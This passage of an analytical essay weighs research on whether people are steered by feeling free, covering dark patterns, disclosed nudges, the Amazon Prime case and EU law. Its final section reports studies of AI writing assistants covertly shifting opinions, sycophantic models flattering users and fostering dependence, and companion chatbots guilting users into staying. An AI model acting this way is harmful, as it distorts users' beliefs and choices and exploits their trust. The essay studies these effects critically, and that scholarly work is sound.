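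Two of the printed statistics are wrong. For the overall effect of the lottery in the first study, the article gives F(1,130) = 7.71 with p < .001, but that F corresponds to p of about .006. This error hardly matters, since the result is still significant and the figures for the intrusive questions are consistent. For the effect of staff access when publication was certain, the article gives t(98) = 0.864 with p = .052, but that t corresponds to p of about .39.

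The t is more likely to be right than the p. With four equal groups and similar variation in each, the t for the interaction should be roughly the difference between the two separate t values divided by √2. The t for staff access in the lottery was 3.92, so this gives

(3.92 − 0.864) / √2 ≈ 2.16,

and squaring it gives an F of about 4.7, near the reported 4.12. A t large enough to produce p = .052 would imply an F of only about 1.9. (The check assumes that all the tests used the same questions.) If the t is correct, staff access made no detectable difference once publication was certain, which fits the argument about distraction better than the printed p-value does.

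The third study is the most interesting because it gave people more control, whereas the lottery had taken some away. The researchers asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about matters such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, for possible publication in a research bulletin. In the basic version, answering a question meant agreeing to publication of the answer. In two other versions, the researchers would publish answers only if students ticked a box, either one box covering all their answers or a separate box beside each question. A fourth group had the single box and further boxes for permission to publish their gender, age and country of birth.

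Unlike the basic group, these students could answer honestly and keep the answers out of print, yet they released more. Disclosure for publication was about 25 percentage points higher than in the basic version with the single box and 36 points higher with a box for each question. Every student who saw the single box ticked it. Everyone in the fourth group agreed to publish all three personal details, even though such details make it much easier to identify someone.

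Giving people control can lead them to disclose more about themselves, but it is less clear that the *feeling* of control is the cause. Students may have disclosed more because a consent box suggested a careful research team. They also ticked the single box before they saw the questions, and may have wanted to be consistent after agreeing to publication. Brandimarte and colleagues tested whether reduced concern about privacy explained the result. Adjusting for it lowered the effects of the three versions from 25, 36 and 24 points to 22, 30 and 18, so it accounts for only an eighth to a quarter of each effect.

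The same team also mentions another study with consistent results, so the evidence for the lottery's effect comes from more than one sample. But one group of researchers ran all the studies, recruiting similar students in similar places. The history of the essay experiments suggests that a large replication by other researchers would deserve much more weight. Until there is one, the privacy studies offer moderate support for the idea that people who feel in control disclose more, and weaker support for the idea that the feeling itself causes them to do so.

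### Controls that do nothing

A control that does nothing should provide a cleaner test, because it can make people feel in charge without changing what they can do. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. Settings that didn't work raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When a feed didn't match what people had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the control was random.

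Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, again including Vaccaro, looked for the reason in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025). In the main experiment, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and some had an identical slider that only showed them different random portions of the feed. Others had a button that swapped the first two threads, and others had no control. The team worked out what each of four explanations would predict.

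| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the slider to improve the feed, so they see an improvement | Those who use either slider feel more in control and so more satisfied | Small gains, as predicted |
| People have learned to associate clicking with reward | Pressing the swap button raises satisfaction | No practical gain |
| People like having a control available | Satisfaction rises even among those who never use the slider | No gain |
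| Random order turns up more varied posts | A shuffled feed with no slider is more satisfying than a chronological one | No practical gain |

The overall effect was far smaller than before. The largest gap between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with an estimated 96% probability that it was below 0.45. This gap was between people with a working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no control, so the fake slider alone probably added even less.

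Only the explanation based on expectations remained, and the evidence for it is modest. Just 28% of the people with the fake slider used it. Using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. But people chose whether to use the slider, so the comparison has much the same weakness as sorting students by how free they say they felt. Hsu and colleagues adjusted for several differences between users and non-users, such as how much control people generally feel they have over events. They did not measure expectations, because asking about expectations can change them.

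The earlier effect was probably larger partly because the fake control had some use. Vaccaro and colleagues showed people ten posts at a time, so moving even a random slider let them see posts they would otherwise have missed. In the later experiment, people could simply scroll. That experiment also has limits, since people browsed for only a minute and the team discarded more than a third of the eligible responses as poor in quality. But a follow-up with 123 regular Twitter users also found hardly any difference in average satisfaction. Those who had a slider and left it alone still tended to feel more in control, but they did not enjoy the feed more.

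It may also be harder to create an illusion of control than critics assume. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found that choosing between equivalent options rarely made anyone more optimistic. They had expected to confirm psychologists' long-held belief that people who pick their own lottery ticket think it more likely to win. Where choosing did seem to raise optimism, some participants had already believed that the options differed and chose accordingly. The result counts against the idea that a company can make people feel powerful just by giving them something to choose, although feeling likely to win isn't the same as feeling free.

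The feed experiments did not measure whether a useless slider made people watch for longer, click on more adverts or follow more recommendations. Satisfaction is not evidence of compliance, because a person can enjoy a feed more without becoming easier to steer, or keep scrolling while enjoying it less. Hsu and colleagues do describe a case in which a false display changed behaviour. The dating site OkCupid told some users that they were highly compatible with a potential partner regardless of their real score, and those users were almost twice as likely to start a conversation and keep it going. But this worked by misinforming people about each other, not by making them feel freer.

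### How much of the dependence claim survives

The best-designed of these experiments gives the dependence claim the least support. Vaidis and colleagues randomly assigned thousands of participants to feel more or less free and confirmed the difference with a questionnaire. Those made to feel freer showed no extra change in belief and complied slightly less. The privacy experiments found effects in the direction the claim predicts, but they changed how certain publication was, or what people could actually do, along with the feeling of control. The studies of the phrase "but you are free" measured actual compliance, but the more trustworthy ones don't establish whether the phrase raises or lowers compliance.

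A weaker claim fits the results better. People may resist when they feel pushed, but if they already feel reasonably free, making them feel freer may not make them more compliant. That would explain why threatening language reliably provokes reactance and why reminders of freedom have so little effect. It would give a company a reason to avoid nagging its users, but not to add sliders to its app just to make them feel in control. It also brings the dependence claim close to the concealment claim, since one way to avoid seeming to push people is to influence them without their noticing. Experiments that disclose a nudge can test whether going unnoticed matters.

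A company might still profit from controls that please people, such as the delivery app's polite dessert offer, if fewer customers leave. An improvement of 0.13 points seems unlikely to keep many customers, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to find out. They observed people for a few minutes or a single session, whereas Han's argument is about habits that form over years.

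## Dark patterns and disclosed nudges: does steering need to go unnoticed?

Two sets of experiments bear on the claim that steering works because people do not notice it. Some researchers expose people to dark patterns of different strengths, and others tell people about a nudge and check whether it still works.

### What a dark pattern does to a decision

Suppose the company behind the video app starts selling a subscription. It could hide something the viewer would want to know, for example by printing "continue without paying" in pale grey or putting the price on a page she has no reason to open. This stops working once someone points it out to her. False urgency is similar. A clock counts down to the end of a special offer and then quietly restarts, which misleads her about how long she has. Once she learns that the deadline is false, the clock no longer pressures her to buy.

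Adding effort works differently, because it still hinders her when she fully understands the design. She can join with one tap, but to leave she has to phone during office hours. Shaming makes one answer feel slightly unpleasant, as when the button for refusing reads "No thanks, I prefer bad films". Recognizing the tactic might remove that feeling, or it might just annoy her.

The company could also tick the box for her, so that doing nothing counts as a yes. Critics of dark patterns call this preselection, while economists call it a default and often recommend it, for instance to enroll employees in a pension.

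The claim that steering must go unnoticed is close to true by definition for hidden facts and false deadlines, because these techniques consist of keeping someone ignorant. The claim is implausible for obstacles. It is hard to predict how knowing about a default would change its effect, and most of the experiments on disclosure are about defaults.

### Pressure that people notice

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports the best-known experiments on dark patterns. In the first, nearly 2,000 American adults answered a survey about privacy and were then told that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection service, free at first and billed monthly after that. The service did not exist, but the participants had no way of knowing this. They could refuse it, but refusing was harder for some groups than for others.

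One group saw two plain buttons, for accepting and declining. In the mild version, the buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". To decline, people had to choose the second, select a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and then give a reason. The aggressive version began with the same two screens. People who still refused had to get through up to three pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown. They were then asked whether they were sure they wanted to decline, and could answer "No, cancel" or "Yes".

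| Version | Signed up | Gain over plain buttons | Mood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain buttons | 11.3% | – | – |
| Mild | 25.8% | 14.5 points | No clear backlash |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 30.6 points | Markedly angrier |

The mild version more than doubled sign-ups without upsetting people much, which is what we would expect if it worked by not provoking reactance. But the aggressive version did upset people, and it increased sign-ups by about twice as much. More people in that group abandoned the survey, but counting all of them as refusals only lowers the sign-up rate to about 37%, still well above the rate for the mild version.

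Because the two versions began with the same screens, roughly a quarter of each group would have signed up before any countdown appeared. The other sign-ups in the aggressive group came from people who had already refused twice, of whom between 15% and 22% signed up, depending on how one counts those who left. They almost certainly noticed the pressure. But some may have signed up by accident, since "No, cancel" is easy to misread, and accidental sign-ups would fit the concealment claim.

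In this experiment, the operator lost less from resistance than it gained from pressure. It might lose more over a year, as in the delivery app example, because angry customers can cancel, but the experiment ended too soon to measure this.

Luguri and Strahilevitz ran a second experiment to test the techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Obstruction, unlike the other two, doesn't rely on people missing something. Shaming and claims that many other people had signed up had moderate effects, and messages urging people to act immediately had none. In both experiments, price made no detectable difference when people faced dark patterns, although one would expect people weighing up the offer to care about it.

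Dark patterns can work even on people who are trying to protect their privacy. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a follow-up, *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Dark Patterns?*, by Matthew Kugler, Strahilevitz, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra. The team built common dark patterns into the privacy settings of a video-streaming site and asked participants to choose the most private settings. Obstruction, preselection and confusing wording still led many of them to give up information, even though they understood the task. Repeated requests, which people can't fail to notice, also worked.

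None of these experiments told participants what the designer was up to. For that we need the research on nudges.

### Announcing a default

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete an imaginary advance directive, the form on which patients state what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. For five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube, an answer was already ticked, favouring comfort on some people's forms and prolonging life on others'.

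Among people who had not been warned, 46.9% chose comfort when that answer was already ticked on their form and 30.2% chose it when prolonging life was ticked, a gap of about 17 percentage points. The gap was about 10 points (50.7% against 41.2%) among participants who had read beforehand that their form would have answers ticked and that some people were getting the opposite answers. Other participants learned about the default only after completing the form. When they then filled in a fresh form with nothing ticked, the gap was still 11 points.

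The default still influenced participants despite a thorough warning. People often follow a default because they take it for advice, but these participants knew that others had been given the opposite default. It is less clear whether the warning weakened the default's effect. The article gives the number of participants as both 758 and 1,027, and its percentages fit groups of only 104 to 133 people. With groups of that size, the fall of about 7 points has a margin of error of 8 to 17 points, depending on how similar each person's five answers were. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants had little reason to resist the default.

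In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each in real money and asked how much they would give to a fund that buys and destroys carbon emission permits. Some students had to type in an amount. Others saw a button for giving €8, the default, and another for choosing a different amount. Some in this second group also read that the default might influence their decision, that its purpose was to encourage higher contributions, or both.

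The default raised contributions even when the students knew its purpose. The result was less clear for students who read only that it might influence them. Students who read a notice did not find the default more threatening to their freedom, or more irritating, than those who didn't. But with only about 43 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate effect of a notice.

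In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants in total. On average, people followed disclosed nudges slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.23).

That advantage is probably not real. It disappeared when the team looked only at studies that included a group without a nudge. In the 14 preregistered tests of behaviour, it was 0.04. Two corrections for missing studies turned it slightly negative, and a third made it larger. Several of the notices also asked participants to help the researchers, which added a second push to the nudge being disclosed.

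To learn whether a notice changes the effect of a default, an experimenter needs a group that sees the notice without the default, and most of these studies don't have one. Michaelsen's (2024) critical review, *Transparency and nudging*, describes an experiment by Paunov and colleagues in which the notice influenced people separately from the default, and apparently by more. If a notice weakened the default's effect but also influenced people in the same direction, the total effect could stay the same, and the default would seem as effective as before.

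Most of the defaults also served a good cause or the participants themselves, unlike those on many commercial sites. In one exception, summarised by the American Marketing Association, someone set a default to "put some money in his own pocket". People judged the arrangement more ethical and were more willing to deal with him again if he admitted this at the start. But the admission did not affect their choices, and they still selected more extras when they had to opt out of them. In a related experiment with apartments, according to Michaelsen, a notice reduced the number of luxury extras people chose, but not the number of environmentally friendly ones.

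### Reading a notice and understanding it

Michaelsen takes seriously the possibility that many participants never took in the notice. In several studies, about half the participants or fewer correctly answered simple multiple-choice questions about its content. People also sometimes notice a default without help. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants noticed unprompted that an option was already selected, and a notice pointing this out raised that share only to almost 60%.

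We can work out how much this matters. Suppose the concealment claim is entirely right, so that a default shifts people who are unaware of it by 30 percentage points and people who are aware of it by nothing. With the awareness rates from those experiments, the average effects would be

without a notice: (1 − 0.33) × 30 ≈ 20 points

with a notice: (1 − 0.60) × 30 = 12 points.

So even if awareness completely cancelled the default's effect, the notice would reduce the average effect by only about 40%. Loewenstein and colleagues found a drop of about that size, from 17 points to 10. On its own, their study is therefore compatible with the concealment claim, although people usually cite it as evidence against the claim.

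The pooled results are harder to reconcile with a 40% reduction. An earlier meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues put the average effect of a default at 0.68 standard deviations, so a 40% reduction would be a drop of 0.27. The main estimate from Bruns and colleagues is positive, so it doesn't indicate a drop. In the preregistered tests, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.13. Only under the most pessimistic correction, which gives an estimate of −0.09, does the interval (−0.27 to 0.08) just reach a drop of that size. Even if the defaults in these studies were only half as strong as usual, the preregistered tests would exclude a 40% reduction.

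So the claim that steering must go unnoticed fails for defaults, at least for the kind researchers have mostly tested, where people give up a few minutes or a little money they have just received. A few studies also checked who had understood the notice, and Michaelsen reports that people who were aware of the default acted much like everyone else. Part of the reason may be that changing a default takes effort even for people who know about it, and that people who are unsure what they want may welcome a starting point.

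Disclosure does sometimes weaken a nudge. In an experiment by Gråd and colleagues, a notice cut the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. In another study, a notice weakened a message about other people's choices when the message nudged participants towards a risky lottery. Michaelsen suspects that disclosure matters more when a nudge goes against people's own values. That seems likely, but few studies have tested it.

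The relationship between researchers and participants may also have hidden some resistance. In many of the experiments, the default was to answer extra survey questions without pay, so a notice made it clearer what the researcher wanted. People who depend on researchers to approve their work and pay them have a reason to go along that an airline's customers don't have. Only two of the experiments in the 23 publications took place outside the laboratory or an online survey. Both were about food, and the notice made hardly any difference in them (0.02 standard deviations).

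Almost nine in ten of the pooled effects concern defaults, so they are little help in predicting how disclosure would change the effect of a personalised ranking. A default is a single visible suggestion, but the viewer with the video app would have to keep a general warning in mind through hundreds of small choices, without knowing which videos the ranking had moved up.

### How free people feel when someone explains the nudge

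Rousseau's pupil feels free because he doesn't know what his tutor has arranged. If the same is true of adults, explaining a nudge to them should make them feel less free, even when they keep doing what it encourages.

In *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, Wachner, Adriaanse and de Ridder asked people to imagine making a choice with a default and to predict how autonomous they would feel. Participants expected to feel less autonomous, mainly when the description mentioned that most people are unaware of such influences. They expected to feel no less autonomous with a message about what others had chosen than with a neutral choice.

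The same team then compared predictions with experience in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* (Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder, 2021). Participants in a five-minute online survey could choose a version that took five minutes longer for no extra pay. For some, the longer version was already selected. Participants rated statements such as "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself" on a five-point scale.

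In the largest of the three studies, with 1,322 people, those who only imagined the choice expected an explained default to reduce their autonomy. Those who made the choice felt just as autonomous with the default as without it, and explaining the default made no difference. In the previous study, with 454 people, the default led more people to do the longer survey, again without affecting how autonomous they felt. Michaelsen reports that Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder also found no change in felt autonomy when they disclosed a nudge in an earlier experiment with 905 people, described in *The influence of nudge transparency on the experience of autonomy*.

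This is good evidence for the coexistence claim. It goes a little further than the trial with the AI coding agent, because some people here knew about the steering and still felt free. That counts against the idea that people feel free only because nobody has told them they are being steered. But the participants stood to lose only five minutes of their time. Researchers who study dark patterns seldom measure felt autonomy this carefully, so we know less about whether people feel as free after an app has obstructed them. The anger in Luguri and Strahilevitz's aggressive group suggests that they don't.

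### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in June 2023 over how customers joined and left Prime, its paid membership for faster delivery and other benefits. The allegations about joining and about leaving correspond to two kinds of dark pattern.

Joining took one or two clicks. According to the FTC, customers at checkout saw a large button offering free, fast delivery and a much less prominent link to decline, worded along the lines of "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". In some versions, the FTC said, the button to complete the purchase did not make it clear that the customer was also joining Prime. This half of the case is mostly about hiding things. A customer who never realised she had joined had no reason to feel pushed, or to cancel until she looked at her bank statement.

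Cancelling was harder. Amazon called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. A customer first had to find the page for managing her membership and ask to end it. The next page listed the benefits she had used and gave her the option to keep them. Another showed cheaper or different plans. The last had alternatives such as pausing, along with the button that ended the membership. If she clicked the wrong option, she could leave the process without having cancelled.

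Anyone trying to cancel will notice obstacles like these, yet they seem to have worked. Business Insider reported in 2022, citing internal documents, that cancellations had fallen by 14% at one point in 2017 after Amazon introduced the process. This is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised test, so other factors may have contributed.

Documents the FTC obtained show that people inside Amazon had discussed the problem. One comment described driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world", and another called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". The FTC alleged that executives slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier because these reduced Amazon's income. If so, Amazon's decisions followed the logic of the delivery app whose customers can't easily leave.

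Amazon simplified the cancellation process in April 2023, shortly before the lawsuit. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before telling them the terms of Prime. A jury trial on the remaining claims began a few days later, but Amazon settled almost at once for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling as easy as joining. Because of the settlement, the jury never decided whether the cancellation process was illegal.

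### What European law prohibits

European legislators have not relied on the concealment claim. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that "otherwise" materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The word "otherwise" means a design can break the rule without deceiving anyone. The article also lets the European Commission issue guidance on three practices that users can easily notice: giving some choices more prominence, repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

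However, the article doesn't apply to practices that the EU's older laws on unfair commercial practices and data protection already cover, and those laws cover many of the dark patterns that shoppers encounter.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is narrower. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if nobody intended to distort people's decisions. Subliminal techniques go unnoticed by definition, but according to an introductory passage of the Act, the other techniques can include ones that people are aware of and still cannot control or resist. Few video feeds would meet the harm condition, and a pre-ticked box for a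 newsletter would not.

The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design more directly. It held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. At the end of 2026 the Act is at most a proposal, and it cannot bind any company until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

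## AI assistants that shift opinions and choices

Someone using an AI assistant types a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. She has better reason to feel in charge than someone scrolling through a video feed, which starts before the viewer has said what they want. If control works best on people who feel free, assistants should be more effective at controlling people than feeds are.

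Assistants also give users fewer signs of what was left out than feeds do. A feed shows a list, but an assistant usually gives one answer, and the user never sees the others it could have given. When an assistant helps with writing, its words go out under the user's name.

It is harder to say whether an assistant's influence counts as steering. Assistants run on language models, which write by repeatedly predicting likely next words. A model may favour one side because the operator gave it hidden instructions, which is steering, or because of the texts it learned from, in which case the bias may be unintended. A third case falls between these. Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of answers, so a model can drift towards whatever pleases people at the time, and a company that wants users to return has little reason to correct this. Users can't tell these cases apart from the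 answer alone.

### Suggestions inside the user's own sentences

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that suggested text whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word or ignore. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society in one group and that it is bad in the other.

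Both groups were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue their assistant's side. Some of this was convenience, since people who finished quickly leaned further towards that side. But the assistant also affected their answers to a later survey, in which 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. That is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted people by 0.19 in the other direction. The two assisted groups therefore ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart, which is the fairer comparison because only the assistant's opinion differed between them.

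Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought so, as did 30% of those who disagreed with it. Between a fifth and a third said the assistant had influenced their argument. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask how free people felt, but about a quarter accepted no suggestions, so ignoring the assistant was evidently easy.

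*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total, on subjects such as the death penalty. Participants again shifted their attitudes towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of it. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the second experiment also measured attitudes beforehand and found no such shift in the control group. A summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale.

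The suggestions influenced people more than similar text they simply read, so exposure to the arguments can't explain the whole effect. Jakesch and colleagues had proposed that people may infer their opinions from what they write, much as the students who had to argue for higher fees became slightly less opposed to them. But Scientific American reports that attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text. Perhaps having to consider a suggestion while forming a thought is enough to change what people go on to think.

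Williams-Ceci and colleagues also told some people about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote. Neither warning reduced the shift, which counts against the claim that steering depends on people not noticing it. This evidence isn't decisive, because someone who knows that an assistant may be biased still has to recognise the bias in a particular sentence, and a suggestion that completes her own half-formed thought won't look biased. The experiments on nudges had a similar problem, as people read notices without taking them in. A stricter test would be to tell people, with each suggestion, which way the assistant leaned.

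Both sets of experiments show that an operator could steer people this way, but not that any company has. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model's output may also be slanted by accident, which could shift millions of people's opinions in the same direction.

### Models that take the user's side

A writing assistant that favours one view pulls people towards it, even if they may not share it. AI models also push people further into views they already have through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

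They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those who got replies supporting their side were about one point more convinced that they were in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people only imagined being in a quarrel and read a single reply.

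People also preferred the model that flattered them. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants in the live chats rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

These results are weaker than they seem because the other model in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People preferred the flattering model to this critical one, but they might have liked a model that gave both sides a fair hearing just as much. We also can't tell how much of the one-point gap arose because the flattering model made people surer of themselves and how much because the critical model made them less sure. And since these were people's own conflicts, some of them may have been in the right. The flattering model was at least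 realistic, because it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

Participants did not seem to notice the flattery. Some called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", and such remarks were about as common for the critical model. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the reply had the same influence whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. But those who believed it came from an AI did not necessarily know that it was biased in their favour.

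In that experiment, the researchers also found that flattery had a larger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. The dependence claim requires a similar interaction, but with felt freedom in place of perceived objectivity. The researchers measured perceived objectivity instead of assigning it at random, so people who found the adviser objective may have differed in other ways. An experiment of the same design that varied how free people felt would directly test the dependence claim.

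Probably no one at an AI company wants people to stop apologising to their flatmates. That effect looks like a by-product of training models on approval. But return visits do earn the company money. If a company knows that flattery brings people back and keeps the flattery for that reason, it is steering them towards using the product, and the loss of apologies is a side effect. Cheng and colleagues show that companies have this incentive, but not that any company has acted on it.

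### Companion apps and the moment of goodbye

The operator's interest is easier to see in companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot and earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had an AI model pose as a user, chat briefly with six of these apps and say goodbye 200 times to each. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making her feel guilty or hinting that she would miss something. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

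The team then copied these tactics in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion built for the study, sent a farewell from a short menu, and got one of six replies. They could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers also coded how people responded in 250 of the chats that continued after a manipulative reply. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to quit such an app.

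| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time people stayed | Hostile or uneasy responses, among those who wrote back | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | – | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 4% | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 33% | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 11% | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 6% | 48 |
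| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 21% | 70 |

The reply that promised one more thing kept people longest, provoked the least hostility and did not make them more likely to want to quit. This fits Han's theory of friendly power. But wanting to know what the thing was also gave people a reason to stay, so we can't attribute the reply's success to how free they felt. The reply in which Jessie grabs the user's arm is harder for the theory to explain. It was the most coercive of the six and made people angry, yet they stayed about four times as long as after a neutral goodbye.

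In the coded chats, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, some reassuring Jessie that she had done nothing wrong. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that some stayed just long enough to object. Enjoyment explained neither. De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure how autonomous people felt, but people who are annoyed and keep saying they want to leave are poor examples of feeling free while being steered.

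Participants stayed at most about 80 seconds longer on average, and they said goodbye because the experimenters told them to. A user who needed to be somewhere might leave sooner, and one who had talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it much harder to leave.

In the experiment, the researchers steered people on purpose, but the audit can't show whether the companies do. An engineer may have written instructions to delay goodbyes, or the model may have learned clingy replies from romantic fiction, and on several of the apps users create the characters. The difference between Flourish and the others suggests that companies can prevent such replies. If a company measures how long people stay and keeps the replies because they work, it is steering people even if nobody wrote the replies for that purpose.

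### What shows up in real conversations

Experiments can show how an assistant can affect people, but not how often it does. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper.

They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. The definition doesn't mention how she feels, so it concerns actual autonomy more than felt autonomy. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, or the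 user handed over many of her decisions to Claude.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to value judgments and to actions were less common. Moderate or severe cases made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. At these rates, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 that carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality.

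In some conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief and often acted on it, and in 0.018% they had done something they later appeared to regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had already adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values got ratings well below average, partly because the researchers used regret as one of the main signs to identify these cases.

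The ratings fit the finding that people like being agreed with, but they are weaker evidence. Most people never rate a conversation, those who do may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. A thumbs up also expresses approval, which people can give without feeling free. In the more extreme conversations, some users called Claude "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions or said they couldn't think for themselves. Some of this was role-play, and Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself. But where the deference was sincere, users gave up control openly, and a theory in which control works through the feeling of freedom doesn't explain why.

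All these counts depend on labels that another Claude model assigned. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, but rating a "severe" case as "moderate" counts as a match by that standard. Because severe cases are so rare, even a low error rate could distort the totals. If the model wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce 50 false alarms in every 100,000 conversations, when the reported total for the most common category is only 76. The counts are also likely to miss real cases. An initial filter discarded roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations, and the model saw each conversation alone, so it would miss anyone who regretted a decision later and never told Claude. A model might also fail to recognise flattery that it would have written itself. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their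 figures as precise rates, and the comparison between relationships and software is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

The analysis is best read as evidence of unintended influence, since it gives no sign that Anthropic wanted any of this. The team also tested a preference model, a program companies use in training to score answers by how well people are likely to receive them. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. So this part of the training did not seem to push Claude towards such replies, but it did not discourage them either.

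### Approving what the software has already ranked

At work, the final say is often a matter of approval. Take a recruiter like the one in Bader's autonomy paradox, whose software cuts 200 applications to a shortlist of five, from which she picks one. If we measure a choice by how many times it halves the field, the software contributed

log₂(200 / 5) ≈ 5.3 halvings,

and she contributed log₂(5) ≈ 2.3. Her choice among the five was free, but the software did about 70% of the narrowing, and she may never have looked at the other 195 people.

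If her employer set the criteria and she agrees with them, the software is a tool that saves her a week of reading. An outsider would be steering her choice if the company that sells the software moved up candidates who had paid for a premium profile. She would approve a shortlist in much the same way in both cases, and might feel equally responsible for the result.

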